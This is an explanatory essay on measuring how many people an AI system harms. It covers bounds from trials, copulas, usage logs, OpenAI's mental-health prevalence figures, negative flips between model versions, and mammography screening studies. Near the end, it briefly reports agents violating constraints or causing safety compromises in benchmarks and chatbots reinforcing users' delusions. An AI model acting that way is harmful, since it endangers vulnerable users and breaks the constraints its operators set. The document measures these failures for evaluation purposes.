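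Without an assumption about the correlation, the share of patients whom the procedure harmed could be anywhere from 7.4% to 29%. Assuming a non-negative correlation lowered the upper limit to 20.7%. This assumption narrowed the range much more than it did for the health assistant because about a third of the patients died, which left far more room for a negative correlation.

An upper limit on the correlation is also informative. If experts believe the correlation for the health assistant is at most 0.8, the assistant must harm at least 0.7% of people, even though it reduces admissions on average. The harm rate can be zero only if the correlation reaches 0.88.

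Wu and colleagues show that this threshold gets closer to 1 as the average effect shrinks. If a system raises the odds of a good outcome by only 1%, it must harm someone unless the correlation is at least 0.995. Average effects in A/B tests are often tiny. A developer who claims that an update with such a small effect harms nobody is also claiming that it changes hardly anybody's outcome.

### Where a correlation comes from

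Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, suggest asking how much of the variation between people comes from stable traits that affect both outcomes in a similar way. In their example of a drug for high blood pressure, genes, stiff arteries and long-term habits influence a patient's blood pressure with or without the drug, so patients with unusually high readings in one case would tend to have them in the other. The researchers consider a correlation above 0.5 between the two outcomes reasonable in cases like this.

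Frailty plays the same role for the health assistant. Even if the two outcomes are independent among frail people and among everyone else, their correlation in the whole population is 0.53, because frail people often go to hospital either way.

Bodik and colleagues turn this idea into a method. A company that has detailed medical records for only some participants can use them to estimate how much correlation the extra characteristics produce. If the unexplained part of the correlation isn't negative, that estimate is a lower limit on the total correlation. In the frailty example, the correlation would be at least 0.53 and the harm rate at most 2.9%, compared with a ceiling of 3.6% from the frailty data without any assumption.

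For long-term illness, the same calculation instead gives a slightly negative correlation of −0.04, because people with an illness had the highest risk without the assistant and the lowest with it. As Bodik and colleagues warn, hidden traits that change how a treatment works can weaken or even reverse the correlation.

### Copulas for outcomes on a scale

For outcomes with many levels, such as a symptom score, a correlation alone doesn't determine the harm rate. Analysts also need a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint distribution. The trial provides the distributions of scores with and without the system, and the copula specifies how often a high score in one condition goes with a high score in the other.

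The usual choice is the Gaussian copula. It converts each score into its rank within its own distribution, converts the ranks into positions on a bell curve, and assumes that each person's two positions follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a chosen correlation. If the scores themselves also follow bell curves and higher scores are better, the harm rate has a simple formula:

harm rate = Φ(−d / σ), where σ = √(σ1² + σ0² − 2rσ1σ0)

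Here d is the average improvement, σ1 and σ0 are the standard deviations of the scores with and without the system, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose that a chatbot raises a wellbeing score by 2 points on average and that the standard deviation is 10 in both groups.

| Correlation | Share of people whose score falls | Share whose score falls by at least 5 points |
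|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 44% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, a third of users are worse off, though most of them only slightly. Moving from 0.9 to 1 changes that share far more than moving from 0 to 0.5, and it is hard to imagine an expert judging a correlation that finely. If the company counts only larger losses, its figure is more relevant to safety and less sensitive to the exact correlation when the correlation is close to 1.

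The shape of the copula is another assumption. Bodik and colleagues favour a Gaussian copula partly because nobody observes the two outcomes together, so there is no data to fit a more flexible one. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) use a copula to penalise harm when training decision-making systems, and they recommend trying a range of correlations instead of fixing one.

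*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) instead combines several trials and assumes that certain relationships carry over from one to the next. This replaces an assumption about individuals with one about how similar the trials are.

### An assumption that experiments can check

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, compare an untestable monotonicity assumption with a testable one. In the systems they study, a classifier processes a picture and produces a shortlist of possible labels, and a person must choose from that list. The system does harm when someone who would have chosen the right label unaided chooses a wrong one from the shortlist. This is certain to happen to such a person if the shortlist omits the right label, but it can also happen if the shortlist includes it.

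The untestable assumption is that anyone who would find the right label in a longer list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. No experiment can check this, because it compares one person's answers to the same picture under two conditions with everything else unchanged. If the assumption holds, a shortlist that includes the right label never causes an error that the person would have avoided unaided. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which people are right unaided but the shortlist omits the right label. Researchers can calculate it from people's unaided answers and the classifier's shortlists before anyone uses the system.

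The testable assumption is that, for a given picture, people are right at least as often with a shorter list that contains the right label as with a longer one. Because this concerns only success rates, a shortlist containing the right label could still cause some individuals to err who would have been right without it, so the harm rate has a range. The lower limit is the figure from the untestable assumption. The upper limit adds all the cases in which people are wrong unaided even though the shortlist would contain the right label. When the shortlist contains that label, it can't harm people more often than they are wrong with it, and by assumption they are wrong with it no more often than they are unaided.

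The experiments used everyday photographs that researchers had distorted to make them harder to recognise. One dataset contained 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, who sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Another contained 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used shortlists. Under the untestable assumption, every system that restricted people's choices did some harm. For the most distorted pictures in the analysis, none of the most accurate settings kept the harm rate below 1%. For clearer pictures, accuracy and avoiding harm hardly conflicted.

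Straitouri and colleagues then checked the testable assumption. They had too few answers to examine each picture separately, so they grouped the pictures by label and difficulty and compared how often people succeeded with lists of different lengths. They also made this comparison separately for more and less skilled people. Shorter lists did raise success rates, except when the task was very easy.

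However, this assumption often gave a wide range. For one classifier and the most distorted pictures, the upper limit was about 23% at every setting, which is roughly how often people were wrong unaided. If people using the system in a randomised trial were wrong in fewer than 23% of cases, their error rate would give a tighter upper limit without any assumption. The assumption that the experiments support therefore adds little, and the precise estimates of harm depend on another that nobody can test.

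### Which AI systems fit these assumptions

Monotonicity is relatively plausible for a shortlist because a shortlist only removes options. A company could make a similar argument for a tool that can only add findings to an X-ray after a radiologist has recorded a verdict. Such a tool could cause a missed tumour only if radiologists became less careful because they expected a second check. But it could also cause unnecessary biopsies, so "no harm" might be defensible for one outcome and plainly false for another.

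*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower assumption for diagnostic tools, that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than an incorrect one would. The paper uses this assumption to estimate, without a new trial, how an updated model would affect average outcomes. This shows how a developer might test an assumption about a specific mechanism, but it doesn't give a harm rate.

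The test looks at patients in an earlier trial of two models for whom the models disagreed and one was right. If these patients did better on average in the group with the wrong model, the assumption is false. This could happen if doctors act against the model's predictions. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because the test compares averages and a future model might behave differently.

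Zhang and colleagues also assume that doctors rely more on models that perform better, which makes correct predictions more useful and incorrect ones more dangerous. A doctor might then harm a patient by acting on a more accurate model's mistake, when they would have ignored the same mistake from a model they trusted less. In that case, an upgrade that makes fewer mistakes would still violate "no harm".

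General-purpose chatbots fit these assumptions much less well. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) notes that surgery has known risks, so it may worsen some cancer patients' chances. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot known to make mistakes. It might persuade one person with chest pain to call an ambulance and reassure another who should have called one, which would violate both "no harm" and "no help".

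A more basic difficulty is that a chatbot's output varies. As Wu and Wang explain, the standard framework of potential outcomes requires a treatment to have only one version. A chatbot can give different advice about the same symptoms to two people, or to one person on different days. Someone's outcome "with the assistant" then depends partly on which answer they happen to get.

This kind of luck weakens the correlation because it affects only the outcome with the assistant. In a simple model that Bodik and colleagues describe, the correlation is 0.8 if stable traits account for 80% of the unexplained variation in both outcomes. If they account for only 40% of the unexplained variation in the outcome with the assistant, the correlation falls to 0.57.

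Personalisation can make matters worse, because a chatbot's answers depend on the user's own traits. Someone who describes symptoms vaguely, or who pushes the chatbot towards the answer they want, might do badly with it but well with a telephone helpline. Someone who finds it hard to talk to strangers might have the opposite experience. Such traits push the two outcomes in opposite directions, as long-term illness did in the example.

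How much this matters depends on the outcome. Most emergency admissions probably result from conditions that a chatbot conversation would do little to change, so a high correlation is plausible for them. It is much less plausible for harms the conversation itself causes, such as when a user acts on dangerous advice.

### Whether to state an assumption or report the range

Liang and Wu object to this whole approach because they regard conclusions that depend on untestable assumptions as unreliable. They also point out that a sensitivity analysis doesn't remove the problem, since it is hard to choose a reasonable range of correlations without good background knowledge. On this view, the company should report only that the harm rate is between 0% and 8%.

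But someone still has to decide whether to release the assistant, and a range of 0% to 8% may be too wide to decide on. The decision-maker is then likely to make their own assumption, quite possibly "no harm", which nobody else will be able to examine. If the company states its assumption openly, doctors and regulators can at least dispute it. They may also know enough to reject parts of the range, such as the 8% ceiling, which is possible only if everyone who would go to hospital with the assistant would not have gone without it.

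It therefore seems better to report the full range first, and then show what each further claim would require. To claim a harm rate below 1%, the company would need a correlation above 0.76. Few people can judge that number directly, but it means that more than seven in eight people who go to hospital with the assistant would have gone anyway. Doctors could review a sample of admissions and judge whether that is believable. If they can't support it, the company can't claim a harm rate below 1%, but a smaller overlap would still support a weaker claim. For example, if half of those people would have gone anyway, the harm rate would be 4%.

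## What usage logs add

A company needs more data to narrow the range without an untestable assumption. Once its product is on the market, the company has usage logs, which record what people did when they chose for themselves between the system and the baseline. Suppose the company releases the health assistant and half the population chooses to use it. The company links its logs to hospital records, which also cover people who never tried the assistant, and finds these shares of the whole population.

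| | Emergency admission | No admission | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used the assistant | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Did not use it | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| Total | 13% | 87% | 100% |

A harmed user must have been admitted to hospital, so these records show that the assistant harmed at most 5% of the population, or one user in ten. The lower limit is zero, because all the admitted users might have gone to hospital anyway, and larger logs would not raise it.

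The harm rate covers everyone, including people who don't use the assistant. Any of the 42% who did not use it and stayed out of hospital might have been admitted if they had used it. From the logs alone, the harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 47%, a much wider range than the trial's 0% to 8%.

Most developers know less than this table shows. Their own records cover only the people in the first row, and developers can rarely tell from a chat log whether someone later went to hospital.

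### Comparing users with non-users

In the two rows, 10% of users and 16% of non-users had a hospital admission. The assistant may not have caused this difference, because people decided for themselves whether to use it. Health, age and confidence with technology may affect both that decision and the risk of an admission. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can make a harmful system look helpful or a harmless one look dangerous.

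The usual worry with chatbots is that people in difficulty seek them out. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, though her mother knew she was struggling with anxiety and poor sleep. If many people turn to a chatbot because they are already suffering, suicide will be more common among those who discuss it with a chatbot than among those who don't, even if the chatbot has no effect. The same would be true if the chatbot made some of them worse, and logs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

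Confounding can also make a product look safer than it is. In an invented example in *Probabilities of Causation*, 0.2% of the patients who chose a painkiller died, compared with 2.8% of those who did not take it. Yet a trial of the same drug found slightly more deaths with it (1.6%) than without it (1.4%). The drug looked protective in ordinary use only because terminally ill patients avoided it.

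Adjusting for covariates removes confounding only if they capture every relevant difference between users and non-users. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) considers this unlikely in areas such as bail and lending. For instance, a judge who meets a defendant may learn things that the data omit. The paper proposes stating a limit on how much the risk could differ between people who have the same recorded characteristics but received different decisions, and then reporting every result that the limit allows.

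The company could similarly assume that, without the assistant, users' admission rate would be within 5 percentage points of the non-users' 16%, so between 11% and 21%. Since 10% of users had an admission, the assistant would have lowered their rate by between 1 and 11 points. This conclusion depends entirely on the 5-point limit. When Rambachan and colleagues varied their limit in a credit-scoring task, the predictions changed substantially.

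### What OpenAI's prevalence figures can show

The best-known figures from usage logs concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

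These figures measure how common a condition is among users (its prevalence). They are useful for deciding how much effort to put into crisis support, and they show that even a very rare failure could affect many vulnerable people. But they don't show how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT. All 1.2 million might have had the same thoughts anyway. ChatGPT might also have made some people worse, or persuaded some to call a helpline.

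The prevalence of warning signs isn't a reliable upper limit on harm either. The outcomes that matter most, such as a suicide attempt, happen outside the conversation, and a person can come to harm without typing anything a detector would flag. Prevalence would be an upper limit if the warning sign were itself the bad outcome and OpenAI detected every case.

Detectors also produce false positives. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some of them to find a useful share of the real cases, and that they can outnumber the real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that 700 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1,630 people, and more than 60% of those would be false alarms. A company that did not correct for these errors would report a prevalence of 0.16% instead of 0.07%.

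The weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly share. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year is still 0.15% if they are the same people every week, but 7.8% if they are different people each week.

OpenAI also reported that, after an update, ChatGPT's responses in several areas of mental health fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often. This is evidence that the model's behaviour improved, though the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. It does not measure how many users fared better as a result.

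The figures are also hard to track over time. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and tools keep changing. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use. That report concerns a narrower group, so it can't be used to tell whether the shares for all users have risen or fallen.

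### Why incident counts need a denominator

Many public records of AI harm contain only counts. The OECD's AI incident monitor, for example, lists thousands of documented cases. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that such counts mean little unless they are divided by the number of opportunities for harm. If reported incidents double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting and detection may have improved.

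Regulators can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven, but healthcare AI has no such obvious denominator. Santoro considers three: every output of a model, every decision a clinician makes after seeing an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If a hospital recorded 12 injuries in a year in which its AI systems produced 1.2 million outputs, informed 40,000 decisions and were active in 6,000 encounters, the injury rate would be one per 100,000 outputs, three per 10,000 decisions or two per 1,000 encounters. A vendor or a patients' group could therefore choose the denominator that gave the rate it preferred.

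OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. The harm rate is a share of people, so its denominator should be the number of people. A rate per message falls whenever users send more messages, even if the same number of them come to harm.

Santoro says that even a perfectly measured rate of injuries per AI-assisted decision could not show whether the AI caused the injuries, and that finding out would take a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

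### Combining the logs with a trial

In the company's trial, 10% of people had an admission without the assistant and 8% had one with it. When people choose for themselves whether to use it, 13% have one. This rules out monotonicity, which would require a rate between 8% and 10%, and means that many people are choosing the option that is worse for them.

If the trial and the logs describe the same population, simple subtraction shows who these people are:

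1. If nobody had the assistant, 10% of the population would have an admission. Non-users already live without it, and they account for 8 of those 10 percentage points. Current users must account for the other 2.
2. With the assistant, current users account for 5 points. It therefore raises admissions among them by 3 points, so it must harm at least 3% of the population.
3. If everyone had the assistant, 8% of the population would have an admission. Current users account for 5 of those points, which leaves 3 for current non-users. They account for 8 points now, so the assistant would help at least 5% of the population who don't use it.

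The next table converts these figures into rates within each group.

| | Admission rate without the assistant | Admission rate with it | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Users (half of people) | 4% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Non-users (half of people) | 16% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Everyone | 10% | 8% | 3% | 8% |

The company now knows that the harm rate is between 3% and 8%. It also knows that the comparison between users and non-users wrongly suggested that the assistant protected users, because users were healthier to begin with. Without the assistant, only 4% of users would have been admitted, far below the 11% that the company's 5-point limit allowed.

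For the people already using the assistant, the result is more worrying still. In a population of a million, 50,000 users had an admission, and the assistant caused at least 30,000 of those. (The share it caused is the probability of necessity, which matters when one injured user asks for compensation.)

This calculation is the earlier method for covariates, with people's own choice as the covariate. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published the general result in 2000, in *Probabilities of Causation*. Let f be the rate of bad outcomes when people choose freely. The sharp bounds on the harm rate are:

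- floor = max(0, b1 − b0, f − b0, b1 − f)
- ceiling = the smallest of
  - b1
  - 1 − b0
  - the share who used the system and had the bad outcome, plus the share who did neither
  - b1 − b0, plus the share who used the system and were fine, plus the share who did not use it and had the bad outcome

For the assistant, the floor is 3%, the largest of 0%, −2%, 3% and −5%. The ceiling is 8%, the smallest of 8%, 90%, 47% and 51%.

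Tian and Pearl found these limits by writing the problem as a set of equations. People of each of the four types can be users or non-users, which makes eight unknown shares. The trial and the logs together supply six equations, including the one that makes the shares add up to 100%. That leaves one unknown among users and another among non-users, so the result is usually a range.

### When logs narrow the range

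Logs raise the floor only if f lies outside the range between b0 and b1. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) gives the equivalent condition for average effects, which must have opposite signs among people who would choose the system and people who would avoid it. The health assistant meets this condition because it raises admissions by 6 points among users and would lower them by 10 points among non-users. If free choice had produced a rate of 9%, the floor would have stayed at zero.

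Harm can also be detected when people who choose freely do better than either group in a trial. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might kill 10% of patients and save another 10%. If everyone survives when patients choose for themselves, the drug must kill 10% and save another 10%, and patients must somehow be avoiding the option that would kill them.

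Lowering the ceiling on an uncommon outcome is harder, as it is with other covariates, because b0 and b1 must add up to more than 100% among users or among non-users. Mueller and Pearl give an extreme example with the same trial results, in which everyone who chooses the drug dies and everyone who avoids it survives. These figures are consistent only if exactly a tenth of patients choose the drug and all of them would have died without it too. The drug then neither helps nor harms anyone, so the ceiling falls from 10% to zero. Few products have users who are nearly certain to suffer the injury being studied.

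The company also needs data on people who don't use its product. If it knew only that 5% of the population had used the assistant and had an admission, the share of the population that hadn't used it and had an admission might be 4% instead of 8%. The admission rate under free choice would then be 9%, which is compatible with a harm rate of zero.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to narrow the combined range further with covariates, even if no single dataset contains all of them. For example, a company might have users' ages in one dataset and their medical histories in another. The method turns each dataset into constraints on the unknown shares and searches for the smallest and largest harm rates that satisfy all of them. It can also use data on intermediate steps, such as whether a user called a doctor, but only with further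 assumptions about how those steps lead to the outcome.

### A drug that would harm a fifth of men

Mueller and Pearl's main example, also invented, shows how much difference the second source can make. In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 51% of men die with the drug and 79% die without it. The results for women are nearly identical. From the trial alone, the share of either sex harmed by the drug could be anywhere from zero to 21%, the share who survive without it.

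In a later survey, 70% of men choose to take the drug, and the death rate is 30% both among the men who take it and among those who don't. Combining the survey with the trial gives the following death rates.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men who choose the drug (70%) | 30% | 100% |
| Men who avoid it (30%) | 100% | 30% |
| All men | 51% | 79% |

Men who choose the drug and die make up 21% of all men. If every man took the drug, 51% would die, so the other 30% must come from the men who avoid it. Those men are 30% of all men, so all of them would die with the drug. Only 30% of them die without it, so the drug would kill the other 70% of them, or 21% of all men. This raises the lower bound on the share of men the drug would kill from zero to 21%, which is also the upper bound.

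Women also choose the drug 70% of the time, but 73% of those who take it die, compared with 30% of those who don't. The same subtraction shows that no woman who avoids the drug would die with it, and that every woman who chooses it would die without it. The drug therefore harms no women, although the trial results could not distinguish them from men.

Mueller and Pearl describe the result for men as a 21% chance of dying because of the drug. But Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the harm rate is exactly zero among men who choose the drug, so the danger applies only to men who avoid it. The 21% describes what would happen if every man took the drug. The same distinction matters when a developer makes an optional feature on by default. Logs from when the feature was optional might show no harm because the people it would harm had left it off.

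An exact figure is also unusual. As Sarvet and Stensrud show, it requires the degenerate case described earlier, here with people's own choice as the covariate: every man who chooses the drug would die without it, and every man who avoids it would die with it. (Whether such figures should guide treatment at all is a separate dispute, in which Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided".)

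### What has to match

The subtraction works only if the trial and the logs describe the same thing. In particular, they need to share:

- **The population.** Trials often exclude people in poor health, and they include only people who consent.
- **The version of the system.** Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models on simulated users in crisis in 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, against 69% to 82% for some older ones. A trial of one version and logs from another may concern very different products.
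- **The outcome measure.** Both sources must count the same events over the same length of time.
- **The baseline.** If non-users in the logs rely on another chatbot while the trial's control group had none, the two rates without the system aren't comparable.

A mismatch between the trial and the logs can make a harmless product appear harmful. Suppose the assistant makes no difference to anyone, but the trial recruited people who were healthier than average. In the trial, 10% have an admission with or without the assistant. In the whole population, 13% do. The formula gives a floor of 13% − 10% = 3%, so the company would conclude that the assistant injures at least 30,000 people in every million. The same error would occur if the trial counted only overnight stays and the logs counted every emergency visit, or if the trial ran in summer and the logs came from a bad winter. A mismatch can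 also hide harm by moving f back between b0 and b1.

Tian and Pearl's work provides a partial check. Everyone who used the assistant and had an admission would also have had one if the whole population used it, so their share of the population can't exceed b1. Sampling error aside, if the logs put that share at 9% and the trial put b1 at 8%, the two sources could not describe the same population. But the false alarm above would pass this check, because if the admissions were split evenly, users with an admission would make up 6.5% of the population, well below 10%.

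Mueller and Pearl also assume that a person's outcome is the same whether they choose a treatment or a researcher assigns it. They note that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption even for drugs, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can change how patients respond. The assumption may often fail for chatbots because the exposure itself may differ. Someone who seeks out a companion chatbot may talk to it every night for months, while a trial participant given access may open it twice.

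The company could avoid much of this trouble by asking trial participants, before assigning them to a group, whether they would choose to use the assistant. It could then calculate a floor and a ceiling separately for those who said yes and those who said no, using the trial alone, with one population and one outcome measure. According to Sarvet and Stensrud, trials rarely record this intention. People may not do what they say they would, but, as with any covariate, this would only make the range less informative. The company would still need to check that the participants resembled its real users.

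### How much data the combination needs

The combined bounds also have sampling error from both sources. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* that 1,921 people in the trial and 1,921 in the observational data are enough to estimate the bounds within 5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, whatever the true rates are. An earlier method required 6,147 of each. In their simulations, the average error fell below 5 points with fewer than 300 of each.

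With m people in a trial that has two equal groups and n people in the logs, their worst-case margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n))

Even unlimited logs would only reduce the number of people needed in the trial from 1,921 to about 1,537, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't make up for a small trial. Under the same formula, narrowing the margin to one point would take about 48,000 people from each source.

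Some cases may need fewer people. For the health assistant, the floor is f − b0, or 13% − 10% = 3%. With 1,921 people from each source, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%. The interval excludes zero, which is just enough to conclude that the assistant harms someone. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 11,300 people from each source.

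Measuring rare injuries requires far more people. If an injury happens to about one person in 10,000, a margin of 5 percentage points is useless. Estimating the same difference to within half of that injury rate would take roughly 460,000 people in the trial and as many in the logs.

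## Observing both outcomes through repeated tests and simulators

In trials and logs, each person experiences only one of the two outcomes. In software tests, a developer can observe both outcomes for every question by giving it to both the old model and the new one. This works because the old model's attempt has no effect on the new model's. The developer can then count the cases in which the new model does worse.

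This counts harm to a system's output, such as a wrong answer where the old model gave a right one. For a wrong answer to harm a person's life, someone has to ask the question, believe the answer, act on it, and end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. If a new model wrongly tells a user to stop taking a medicine, a pharmacist may correct the mistake in time.

### Negative flips

Researchers call a test item a "negative flip" when the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen, a family of open models. A teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The old model correctly calculated a weekly income of $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which is what you get by counting the weekday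 classes once instead of five times.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) traces the statistics of such paired comparisons to a 1947 paper by McNemar. The usual negative flip rate divides by the number of items the old model got right, not by all items as the harm rate does. If the old model gets 80 out of 100 items right and the new one fails 8 of those, the negative flip rate is 10% and the harm rate is 8%.

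Negative flips are common even in routine updates. Sheng and Lu tested updates of small open models on 500 short programming problems. For each update, they analysed 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved, and the new model failed 17 to 40 of them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. An upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 had a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so the flip rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

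Safety tests show how much a developer gains by using the same items for both models. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran two versions of Claude Opus as coding agents on the same 719 combinations of a task and the software around the agent. We can count a case as bad if at least one of four runs ended in a safety compromise.

| | Bad with Opus 4.8 | Not bad with Opus 4.8 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad with Opus 4.6 | 176 | 227 | 403 |
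| Not bad with Opus 4.6 | 7 | 309 | 316 |
| Total | 183 | 536 | 719 |

If the researchers had tested each version on different cases, they would have learned only that about 56% of cases were bad with the old version and 25% with the new one. Those totals would have been consistent with the update making anywhere from 0% to 25% of cases worse. Because they tested both versions on the same cases, the table shows that the update made 7 of the 719 cases (1%) worse.

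Newer models aren't always safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four.

A developer who could predict negative flips could send the risky questions to the old model instead. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none worked best for every task or every update.

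### What random sampling does to the count

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that even two identical copies of a language model can disagree, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 9% of questions (90% × 10%) will show negative flips between two runs, with a right answer in the first and a wrong one in the second, even though the model hasn't changed.

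Sheng and Lu make each model always pick the most probable next word, which gives repeatable results but can misrepresent a product that samples its answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, instead asked small models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%, while its average accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points higher.

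Cacioli's test for a reliable change is lenient on questions of medium difficulty. It counts any shift of at least two answers out of ten as reliable, and chance would produce a shift that large about half the time if both models had a 50% chance of being right. But among the questions it counted as changed between the two Qwen models, the median shift was nine answers out of ten, so most of those changes were real.

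For a different pair of models, Cacioli compared this method with the usual practice of checking one answer per question. Checking one answer missed 42% of the changes that repeated sampling found, and 25% of the changes it flagged did not count as reliable.

Even unlimited sampling cannot determine how often the two models' successes coincide. Suppose that both models have an 80% chance of answering some question correctly. The old model is right and the new one wrong 16% of the time if their runs are independent, never if they always succeed and fail together, and 20% of the time if their successes coincide as little as possible. The limits of 0% and 20% are the same bounds as for a randomised trial, applied to a single question.

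Corvelo Benz and colleagues link the runs by giving both models the same random numbers. Comparing average accuracy can then take up to 75% fewer samples. They explain that this changes how the outputs pair up but not either model's chance of success. A developer could therefore raise or lower the flip rate just by changing how the test handles random numbers. It seems safer to report how far the chance of a right answer fell on each question, because that doesn't depend on the pairing.

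### Reading the same scan twice

Breast cancer screening shows how much paired tests can reveal when an AI system's output affects people's health. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports results from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists read half of the women's scans with AI support, while two radiologists read each of the other scans without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group.

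The two groups contained different women, so the trial can't show how many cancers the AI-supported process missed that two radiologists would have caught. The two percentages also refer to sets of cancers that aren't comparable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Adding the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening brings the known cancers to about 8.0 and 6.8 per 1,000. AI support may have found some cancers that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed during the follow-up.

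A better comparison includes all the women and uses interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening, as the bad outcome. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Ignoring sampling error, between zero and 1.55 per 1,000 women could have had an interval cancer with AI support that standard reading would have prevented.

In a Stockholm study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system independently read the same scans from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Subtracting the published totals shows what would have changed if the AI had replaced the second radiologist.

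| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | Lost by switching to AI | Added by switching to AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 8 | 19 |
| Women recalled but not diagnosed with cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 152 | 68 |

The switch would have missed 8 cancers that two radiologists found, and recalled 68 women for tests that found no cancer. Comparing separate groups would have shown only the net effect of 11 more cancers found and 84 fewer such recalls.

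Even this comparison isn't exact, because radiologists in the discussions could see the AI's results, which they would not have had under standard care. Dembrower and colleagues think the radiologists were more likely to dismiss scans that only the AI had flagged because they knew two other radiologists had found nothing suspicious.

The hospital investigated suspicious scans no matter which reader had flagged them, so the 8 women whose cancers the switch would have missed were diagnosed anyway. Nobody can observe how those women would have fared with a later diagnosis, or how the 19 others would have fared without the AI. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't compare interval cancers between the two methods. That comparison requires separate groups of women, with each group's follow-up based on only one method.

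Kristina Lång, who leads the Swedish trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team is now running the same AI on the control group's scans. This will show what the AI would have flagged, but not what radiologists would have done with that information.

### Giving one person both versions

Some effects are temporary enough to test repeatedly in the same person. In a crossover trial, each participant uses the system for one period and the baseline for another, in random order. A single-patient trial switches one person between the two many times. Both designs suit chronic conditions whose symptoms come and go, such as insomnia.

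Repeated tests depend on stable conditions. If someone's insomnia is improving anyway, whichever version they try second will look better. The effects of one period also mustn't carry over into the next. Researchers testing a drug can leave a gap for it to wear off, but a user who learns better sleeping habits from a chatbot may keep them after losing access. Their good nights without the chatbot would then make it look less useful than it was, or even harmful. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that humans, unlike language models, can't completely forget their previous thoughts.

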